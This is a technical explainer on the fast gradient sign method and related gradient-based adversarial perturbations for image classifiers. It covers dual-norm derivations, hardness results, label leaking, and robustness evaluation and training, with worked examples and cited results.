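# Formal properties of the fast gradient method and related adversarial perturbations

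## What is a gradient-based adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's output worse, and often wrong. In the usual example, someone changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the object now mislabels it with high confidence. To make a gradient-based perturbation, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels and changes each pixel in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient method does this once. Its best-known form, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), dates from 2014 and still appears in new work, largely because it takes so little computation.

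### Scores, loss and two different gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (for an image, the pixel values), and assigns it to one of K classes. To do so it computes one score per class, z₁ to z_K. Researchers call these scores logits, and the prediction is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

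Researchers commonly read p_k as the model's confidence in class k. The cross-entropy loss is ℓ(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the true label and θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The loss is close to zero when the model's confidence in the true class is close to 1, and it grows without limit as that confidence approaches 0.

Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a perturbation swaps the first two scores, the loss rises to 1.41 and the prediction is wrong. If it only brings them closer, to 1.6 and 1.4, the loss rises to 0.70 but the prediction is still correct. A perturbation can therefore raise the loss without causing an error, although raising the loss usually brings the model closer to one.

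Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise it. This input gradient, g = ∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y), is a vector whose entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as xᵢ increases. Computing g by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating neural networks, takes about one forward and one backward pass through the model.

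### How to measure a small change

Write the perturbed input as x + δ. Whether δ is small depends on the norm, and three norms cover most of the work on gradient attacks:

- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of δ;
- the max norm, also written ℓ∞, the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ1 norm 0.7, ℓ2 norm 0.5 and max norm 0.4. In two dimensions, the points with ℓ1 norm at most 1 form a diamond with corners on the axes. The points with ℓ2 norm at most 1 form a disc that contains the diamond, and those with max norm at most 1 form a square that contains the disc, with corners at (±1, ±1).

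The differences between these shapes grow with the number of coordinates. A perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has max norm ε, but its ℓ2 norm is ε√d and its ℓ1 norm is εd. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM perturbations limited to 4/255 (0.0157) per pixel had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.33 and an average ℓ1 norm of 7.2.

None of these norms is a good model of what people see. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm limits a highly restricted account of real threats, but still use them because a precise limit makes robustness claims testable and a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions.

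### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses a norm and a budget ε, and then wants to solve

maximise ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation set consists of the inputs within the budget, and the robust loss is the highest loss on that set. For images, every pixel must normally also stay in its valid range, which attack code enforces by clipping.

Finding the perturbation in the allowed set that gives the highest loss is hard for a neural network. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are linear functions of the input while the same units are active, and the linear function changes when a unit switches on or off. The number of these linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The highest loss may lie on any piece that the perturbation set touches,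 but the gradient at x describes only the piece that contains x.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given max-norm distance of an input. A fast algorithm for this problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The proof builds a network that computes a Boolean formula, so finding a perturbation that changes the output amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

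*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that maximising the loss itself over a box of perturbations is also NP-hard for some ReLU networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n for networks with n neurons. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the hardness results to ReLU networks that are only four units wide and run repeatedly on their own output.

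All of these are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi chose their networks to make the proof work and did not consider whether training would produce them. In their experiments on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), though, a pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the true distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Hardness therefore rules out a general guarantee, but not methods that usually do well. However, measuring the overestimate requires the exact distance, which is infeasible to compute for most large networks.

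### The fast gradient sign method

The first widely known attacks on neural networks, which Szegedy and co-workers published in 2013, used a general-purpose optimiser and were slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the hard problem with an easy one. Near x, the loss is approximately

ℓ(θ, x, y) + ⟨g, δ⟩,

where ⟨g, δ⟩ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. This expression is the linearised loss. Under the max norm every coordinate has its own allowance of ε, so the attacker spends all of it on each coordinate, in the direction that the gradient indicates. The result is the FGSM formula:

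x′ = x + ε sign(g)

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero. With gradient g = (0.02, −3, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The loss is 150 times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first, yet both move by the same amount, and no other perturbation within the max-norm budget raises the linearised loss further. The sign function is easy to omit when copying the formula. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) prints the formula as x plus ε times the gradient, which is a different step whose length depends on how steep the loss is.

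Goodfellow and colleagues had a larger point to make than speed. Earlier explanations blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued that linear behaviour is enough, given many inputs. Take a model whose score is the weighted sum w·x, with n inputs and weights of average absolute size m. Adding ε sign(w) to the input changes the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

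although no single input has moved by more than ε. (Their text omits the factor ε when it defines the perturbation, but the total includes it.) With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a hundred inputs shift the score by 0.1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and at the same weight size they shift it by about 150. Random noise has no comparable effect, because its pushes in the two directions cancel on average. The argument does hold m fixed while n grows. If a model with more inputs has smaller weights, the shift grows more slowly than n.

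The step from linear models to neural networks was a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that designers choose ReLU units, and the similar maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions), because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. They expected the same behaviour to leave networks open to a linear attack, and reported these results:

| Model and data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
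|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s from MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. Its loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so the single step gives exactly the worst perturbation within the size limit. For the networks, the step approximates the worst perturbation, and the error rates show only that the approximation was good enough to cause misclassifications.

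MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without trouble. Their well-known photograph example, on the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

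### Other ways to set up an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, projecting back onto the perturbation set after each one, and commonly starts from a random point in the set. It is the usual stronger alternative to FGSM, but it requires computing a gradient for every step.

A more basic choice concerns the goal. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for a high loss. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

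minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ.

Szegedy's original attack and DeepFool both look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, whereas other attacks search within a fixed budget. DeepFool repeatedly treats the class boundaries as flat and moves the input to the nearest one. The two goals are closely related, because an input withstands every perturbation of size at most ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, therefore runs each fixed-budget attack at a series of budgets and keeps the smallest one that succeeds, which puts both kinds of attack on the same scale.

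An imperfect attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A fixed-budget attack finds a loss no higher than the true maximum, and a smallest-perturbation attack finds a perturbation no smaller than the true minimum.

### What single steps are used for now

In 2025 and 2026, gradient-based perturbations are used mainly for adversarial training, which fits a model to perturbed inputs. Each training example needs a new perturbation every time it is used, so generating perturbations accounts for most of the computation. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty faster training methods, most of them single-step, under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and reached 37.3% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. PGD training with weight averaging, which smooths the parameters over the course of training, took 7,027 seconds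 and reached 50.5%. NuAT, a single-step method that adds a penalty on inconsistent predictions, reached 50.1% in 2,937 seconds. A single step can therefore be enough for training when combined with a technique such as this penalty. *SORA* (2026) retains plain FGSM training only as a baseline, because models trained that way can suddenly lose their robustness.

Adversarial perturbations also have uses outside security. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a variant of FGSM to perturb the states and actions in the training data for world models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Training on the perturbed data made the models easier to plan with. PGD gave comparable gains but required much more computation.

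FGSM also remains a convenient measurement tool. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* uses single-step attacks to study a network's internal representations, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) pairs FGSM with PGD in a demonstration that students can reproduce. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), FGSM is the main gradient-based part of a broader security score. The hardened models in that work were trained on FGSM perturbations and resisted FGSM better than the other models did. Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model with the attack it was trained on, since the model can adapt to that one attack.

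FGSM was designed to demonstrate that networks behave linearly, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack in a robustness evaluation. Many defences stop FGSM almost completely while other adversarial inputs remain nearby. One cause is gradient masking, where the gradient at x no longer gives a useful direction for the attack. Even without gradient masking, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation, and that only a proof covering the whole perturbation set can settle which.

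The standard test today is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses it to rank them. AutoAttack has the same weakness in a milder form. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note that it does not show how far its result is from the true worst case, and that it tests each model at only one perturbation budget. When they varied the budget under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

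## In what sense is an attack a function of the model, the input and the true label?

FGSM takes a model's parameters θ, an input x and the true label y, and returns one perturbed input. PGD does the same once the attacker has fixed the number of steps, the step size and the starting point. Both are attack maps, which are functions A(θ, x, y) whose output lies in the perturbation set B(x), usually {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

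An attack map must respect the budget, but it need not succeed. The map that returns x unchanged also qualifies.

### Why the label is an argument

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, define a perturbation function of the parameters and the input only, although their strongest attack maximises a loss that also depends on the label. They can leave the label out because they assume that two training inputs with overlapping perturbation sets have the same label, so each training input determines its label.

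Without that assumption, the attack has to depend on the label. Suppose a data set contains the same blurred digit twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 7. A perturbation that makes the model less confident in 1 will often make it more confident in 7, so no function of θ and x alone gives the worst case for both records. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) builds on the work of Gao and colleagues and includes the label as an explicit argument. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) uses a separate map for each label, which is equivalent.

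Many attacks start from a random point, so the same θ, x and y can give different outputs. Pydi and Jog cover this case by assigning each input a probability distribution over perturbed inputs. Randomness does not raise the worst-case loss, because an average of losses over B(x) cannot exceed the highest loss there.

The dependence on θ matters most in adversarial training, where every parameter update also changes the perturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues compute each update as if the perturbed inputs were fixed. For FGSM, differentiating through the attack would not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot anticipate how the attack will respond to new parameters.

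### Surrogate loss and robust loss

The surrogate loss of an attack map is the loss at the input it returns:

ℓ_A(θ, x, y) = ℓ(θ, A(θ, x, y), y).

In the same notation, the robust loss is

ℓ_*(θ, x, y) = sup ℓ(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in B(x).

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum when one exists. Since A(θ, x, y) lies in B(x), ℓ_A ≤ ℓ_* for every attack. The inequality still holds after averaging over a data set. Gao and colleagues prove that training a wide enough network brings the surrogate loss of any attack map down to about the best robust loss available near the initial parameters. However, a low surrogate loss does not imply a low robust loss.

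(Statisticians also use "surrogate" for a loss that is easier to optimise than the error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, use the word in that sense.)

In ordinary evaluation, the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the surrogate loss, by contrast, is biased downwards, so a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of a number that is too low. They call the difference between average robust loss and average surrogate loss the model's obscurity to the attack. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

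They obtained such bounds with PGD and with a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% under the original kind of evaluation to less than 10% under the stronger attacks. The accuracy of an ImageNet defence that removes noise from the input fell from 75% to 0% at 2/255. Adversarial training with PGD kept its accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10.

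An evaluator can also run several attacks and keep the highest loss for each input. The result is still a lower bound on the robust loss, and it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack. The candidates should include the unperturbed input x. Because x is in B(x), the robust loss is at least the clean loss, but a badly chosen attack can give a surrogate loss below the clean loss.

### When a worst input exists

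A continuous function on a closed and bounded set in d dimensions reaches its maximum. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is continuous in the input, and the set of points with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε is closed and bounded, so at least one input in the set maximizes the loss. A maximum may not exist if the set is not closed or not bounded. For example, if the attacker has to stay strictly within ε, a loss that rises all the way to the edge has no maximum.

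There may be more than one worst input. For the loss x² on the interval [−ε, ε], both −ε and ε maximise the loss. If a linear loss does not depend on some coordinate, every allowed value of that coordinate gives the same loss. Defining the worst-case attack as a function therefore requires a rule for choosing among the maximisers.

The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, is not continuous, but it still has a maximum over the set of inputs because it takes only two values. A smallest successful perturbation may not exist, however. If a one-dimensional classifier is wrong exactly when the input is above 0.1, then starting from x = 0, every perturbation larger than 0.1 succeeds, but 0.1 itself does not.

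Other discontinuous losses can fail to have a maximum. If the loss equals x′ for x′ below 0.1 and drops to 0 at 0.1, an attacker who can raise x′ to at most 0.1 can bring the loss as close to 0.1 as desired but can't reach it. This can't happen if the loss is upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump.

Averaging the robust loss over a probability distribution raises a further difficulty. Probabilities are defined only for measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that, for any ε above zero, there is a Borel region such that the set of points within ε of it is not Borel. If a classifier is wrong exactly on that region, the probability that an attacker can cause an error is undefined in the usual framework.

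The remedy is to admit universally measurable sets, to which every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends in exactly one way. The set of points within ε of a Borel region is always universally measurable. Frank and Niles-Weed prove the corresponding result for losses, that if a function is universally measurable, so is its supremum over balls of radius ε. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) gives a short proof that treats the input and label together. Measurability is easy to get wrong, and in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) correct an error about it in their earlier published version. They also prove that, under general conditions, some classifier has the lowest possible error rate under attack.

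This matters for theorems about the best possible classifier, because the candidates include very irregular ones. It does not affect experiments on a finite test set, where the average is a finite sum, or continuous losses, whose supremum over balls is also continuous.

If an attack chooses a worst input separately for each x, the resulting map may not be measurable. Pydi and Jog prove that, for the 0-1 loss and a two-class classifier with a Borel decision region, a pair of measurable maps, one for each label, achieves the worst-case error rate. They also prove that, for upper semicontinuous losses, universally measurable maps achieve the worst-case average loss.

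Frank and Niles-Weed also describe an attack that depends on the data but not on θ. For two-class problems, they prove that some perturbed data distributions form an optimal attack on every classifier with the lowest possible robust loss. Such attacks may help to explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another. Under the ℓ2 norm, if the data have a probability density, a map on the inputs produces these distributions. They left open whether the same holds for the max norm and how to compute such attacks.

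### Which label to use

An attacker can put a label other than y into the formula, or use no label at all. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared these single steps:

| Label | Perturbed input |
|---|---|
| True label y | x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y)) |
| Predicted label ŷ | x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, ŷ)) |
| Least likely class t | x − ε sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, t)) |
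| Random class t | x − ε sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, t)) |
| None | a step that raises the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's output distribution |

The sign changes for a targeted attack because the attacker lowers the loss for t, to make the model more confident in t, instead of raising the loss for y to make it less confident in y. With only two classes, a step that makes the model less confident in the true class also makes it more confident in the wrong one.

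An attack that uses the predicted label differs from one that uses the true label only on inputs that the model already misclassifies. On those inputs, the predicted-label attack pushes the model away from its wrong answer and may push it towards the right one. With two classes, the least likely class of a misclassified input is the true class, so the least-likely-class attack also pushes the model towards the right answer.

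Another attack that uses no label maximises the cross-entropy between the model's output distributions at the clean input x and the perturbed input. The gradient of this cross-entropy is zero at x, so a plain gradient step from x does not work.

### The label in the perturbation

A linear model with two classes shows how the perturbation carries the label. Let y be +1 or −1, let the score be s = w·x + b, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−ys)). The input gradient is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM returns

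x′ = x − εy sign(w).

This lowers ys, the margin in favour of the true class, by exactly ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

With w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the clean score is 0.5. If y = +1, the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1) and the score falls to 0.2. If y = −1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and the score rises to 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues give the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), without the factor y. This is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would lower the score to 0.2 and reduce the model's error.

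The two possible perturbations are negatives of each other, so anyone who knows w and sees the perturbation can tell what y is. A model receives only the sum x′, but x′ still contains the perturbation's pattern. If each coordinate of x′ is multiplied by the sign of its weight and the results are added, the perturbation shifts the total by −yεd (when no weight is zero). The size of this shift grows with the number of coordinates.

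This information cannot help the linear model, because an FGSM attack on it always reduces its margin. It can help a nonlinear network, because the loss may rise at first along the gradient direction and then fall below its starting value before the step reaches length ε.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on a mixture of clean and perturbed ImageNet images. One model used FGSM with the true label for both training and testing, and another used the least-likely-class step for both. The table gives the accuracy of their top predictions, with ε on the 0–255 pixel scale:

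| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Single step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained model was about 12 percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at ε = 8, so returning the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues say that a label has leaked when the model is right on an image perturbed with the true label but wrong on a corresponding image perturbed without it. They think this happens because a single step is a simple, predictable transformation that the model can learn to recognise.

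A re-examination of the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the effect because the attack caused many more errors than that.

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until catastrophic overfitting occurred, meaning a sudden loss of robustness to iterative attacks. One such network had 75.9% accuracy on clean images, 99.3% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network predicted that label. A normal network should do so less than 10% of the time. After catastrophic overfitting, the rate reached about 40% for networks trained at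 ε = 8/255 and over 90% for those trained at 16/255. These networks were therefore often predicting the label from the perturbation instead of from the image. The experiment shows that this mechanism exists, but it does not prove that it produced the ImageNet results.

Label leaking has another possible explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it in networks whose training perturbations never used the true label. In these networks, the gradient at a slightly perturbed image was on average weakly negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean image. Moving further in the original direction could therefore lower the loss even if the network had not learned any code for the label. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that recognises the perturbation would also have a loss that starts to fall along it. However,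 avoiding the true label during training is not enough to prevent leaking when the network is tested with FGSM.

### Whether the advice still holds

Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other method that uses the true label, and recommended single steps based on the predicted label or the whole output distribution instead. For training, they recommended the least likely class or a random class. In a comparison that tested most of the models with FGSM at ε = 8, training on the least likely class gave 76.2% accuracy and training on a random class gave 76.5%. Training on the predicted label gave 40.9%, little better than the 37.9% without adversarial training.

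Changing the label does not make a weak attack strong. On images that the model classifies correctly, the predicted-label step is the same as FGSM, so a model that has learned to recognise FGSM perturbations will resist both. Using the predicted label only stops the attack from revealing the true label on images that the model misclassifies. The least-likely-class results in the table above are also a misleading measure of robustness. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated that step many times against a model trained on the single-step version, accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 3.0%.

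Others kept the true label. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) used true-label FGSM for training because it found this version stronger than the least-likely-class and random-class versions, both on a normally trained network and on networks trained with each of the three attacks. Current evaluation also refers to the true label. Scionis and colleagues define an adversarial example as an allowed input whose predicted class differs from the true label, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) judges attacks by how reliably they find small perturbations that cause errors. This fits the definition of robust loss, which assumes that the attacker knows y, since withholding the label can only restrict the attacker's search.

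Leaking can occur even with iterative attacks, although Kurakin and colleagues reported that it disappears with them, presumably because their outputs are more varied. Catastrophic overfitting also occurs in multi-step training if the steps are few or large, as He and colleagues found. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a leak under PGD in tests of defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These defences try to reverse the displacement that an attack causes. When PGD uses the true label on an image that CLIP already misclassifies, the perturbation contains the direction of the true class, and reversing it can move the image into that class. The defence is then credited with restoring a correct answer that CLIP never gave. In some cases the reported accuracy under attack was higher than the undefended model's accuracy on clean images.

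*ReACT-CLIP* remedies this by attacking only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly and passing the others to the defence unchanged. For the attacked images, the true label and the undefended model's prediction are the same, so using either gives the same attack. The original warning still applies to single-step tests of models trained on single steps. For multi-step attacks, it is better to keep the true label, count an input as robust only if the model classifies both the clean and attacked versions correctly, and treat accuracy above the model's clean accuracy as a sign that the attack has failed.

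## Why does the dual norm determine the best single step?

The fast gradient method (FGM) looks for the perturbation δ of norm at most ε that most increases the linearised loss, which means making ⟨g, δ⟩ as large as possible. The dual norm of g is the answer to this problem for a budget of 1:

‖g‖_* = max ⟨g, v⟩ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Writing δ = εv shows that, for any norm, the best gain for a budget of ε is ε‖g‖_*. The remaining steps are to calculate the dual norm and find a perturbation that achieves this gain.

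### Deriving the step

Hölder's inequality settles both for the ℓp norms, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which have the max norm as their limit when p goes to infinity. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

⟨g, δ⟩ ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖g‖_q.

A perturbation with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε therefore cannot raise the linearised loss by more than ε‖g‖_q. For p strictly between 1 and infinity and a nonzero gradient, equality requires each δᵢ to have the same sign as gᵢ and each |δᵢ|^p to be proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Only one perturbation of norm ε meets both conditions:

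δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Multiplying each coordinate of the perturbation by gᵢ and summing gives ε‖g‖_q, the most the inequality allows. Since (q − 1)p = q, the perturbation also has ℓp norm ε, so the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove the formula this way in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) obtain the same step with the sign reversed, because they minimise the linearised margin instead of maximising the loss.

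The three familiar norms give these steps:

- Under the max norm, q = 1 and the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε. This is FGSM, and it gains ε‖g‖₁.
- Under the ℓ2 norm, q = 2 and the step is εg/‖g‖₂, which gains ε‖g‖₂.
- Under the ℓ1 norm, q is infinite and the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|, for a gain of ε‖g‖_∞.

Other values of p fall in between. At p = 3/2, for example, q = 3 and each coordinate moves in proportion to the square of its gradient entry.

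### A worked example

Let g = (3, −4, 0). The table shows how much three directions raise the linearised loss when the attacker scales each one to use the whole budget.

| Direction | Max-norm budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient, (1, −1, 0) | 7ε | 4.95ε | 3.5ε |
| Gradient itself, (3, −4, 0) | 6.25ε | 5ε | 3.57ε |
| Largest coordinate only, (0, −1, 0) | 4ε | 4ε | 4ε |

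Each direction is best for one norm and worse for the others. Scaling the raw gradient to the max-norm budget gives (0.75ε, −ε, 0), which leaves a quarter of the first coordinate's allowance unused and gains 6.25ε instead of 7ε. The shortfall can be much larger when the gradient is uneven. If one entry is 100 and 10,000 others are 1, FGSM gains 10,100ε, while the rescaled gradient gains only 200ε.

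The same ε allows larger perturbations under the max norm than under the other two, so the columns don't show which norms pose a greater threat.

### Ties and free coordinates

Sometimes several steps are equally good. A subgradient of a convex function f at g is a vector v such that f(h) ≥ f(g) + ⟨v, h − g⟩ for every h, and the subdifferential ∂f(g) is the set of all of them. Where f is differentiable, the only subgradient is the gradient. At a kink there are many. The subdifferential of the dual norm at g is

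∂‖g‖_* = {v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and ⟨v, g⟩ = ‖g‖_*}.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) defines the subdifferential of a norm in this form. The subdifferential contains exactly the vectors that solve the attacker's problem for a budget of 1, so the best steps for a budget of ε are those vectors multiplied by ε.

The two definitions agree. If v satisfies both conditions in the set, then for every h

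‖h‖_* ≥ ⟨v, h⟩ = ‖g‖_* + ⟨v, h − g⟩,

which makes v a subgradient. In the other direction, putting h = 0 and then h = 2g into the subgradient inequality forces ⟨v, g⟩ = ‖g‖_*. The inequality then reduces to ⟨v, h⟩ ≤ ‖h‖_* for every h, and this holds only if ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The best step is therefore unique exactly when the dual norm is differentiable at g, and it then equals ε times the gradient of the dual norm at g. For ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the best step is unique for every nonzero g. For the ℓ1 and max norms, it is not unique at some nonzero g, because their dual norms are not differentiable there.

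Under the ℓ1 norm, the best step is not unique when several gradient entries share the largest absolute value. If g = (4, −4, 0), every step ε(t, t − 1, 0) with t between 0 and 1 increases the linearised loss by 4ε. Roth and colleagues divide the budget equally among the tied coordinates. Under the max norm, ties arise when a coordinate has zero gradient. If g = (3, −4, 0), the third coordinate of the step can take any value from −ε to ε without changing the linearised loss, and FGSM sets it to zero only because sign(0) = 0. If the whole gradient is zero, all allowed perturbations are tied. The true loss may still differ between tied steps, since the linearisation ignores curvature.

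### The distance to the nearest class

The same calculation gives the smallest perturbation that has a required effect. To raise a linear function with gradient g by an amount c, the attacker needs a perturbation of norm at least c/‖g‖_*. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, apply this to the gap between two classes. If s_k is the score of class k, the linearised distance from a correctly classified input to class j is

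r_j = (s_y − s_j) / ‖∇s_j − ∇s_y‖_*.

The numerator is the gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close it. If the gap is 1 and the difference of gradients is (3, −4, 0), the distance is 1/7 in the max norm, 1/5 in the ℓ2 norm and 1/4 in the ℓ1 norm. The perturbation is the FGM step for the difference of gradients, with r_j as its budget.

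A perturbation aimed at class j may not produce class j, because a third class can score higher than both j and the correct class y. Huang and colleagues therefore compute r_j for every wrong class and use the smallest. In the linearised model, this is the shortest distance at which any wrong class's score can equal that of y.

Huang and colleagues tested the nearest-class method on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 norm 1.5. It reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers from 97.7% to 7.4%, compared with 20.1% for the ℓ2 gradient step on the loss and 28.7% for the sign step. On LeNet, a small convolutional network, the accuracies were 50.1%, 51.9% and 80.8% respectively. The ℓ2 constraint puts the sign step at a disadvantage because that step is optimal for a different norm. The nearest-class method also needs a gradient for every class, ten times as many as FGM on MNIST, so they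 used the loss-based step for training.

The estimated distance depends on the choice of score. Huang and colleagues use softmax probabilities, but an attacker can also use logits, which rank the classes in the same order. For a linear model with two classes whose logits differ by s, the distance computed from logits is exact. The probabilities differ by tanh(s/2), and the distance computed from them is sinh(s)/s times the true distance. At s = 3, where the model's confidence is about 95%, the estimate is 3.3 times the true distance.

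Balda and colleagues propose the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient, averaged over a test set, as a measure of robustness. It is cheap to compute, but it guarantees nothing about a nonlinear model, whose gradient may be larger a short distance from x. (Their closed form for the smallest perturbation also has a misprint. The power of ‖g‖_q in the denominator should be q, not q − 1.)

### Other norms and the pixel range

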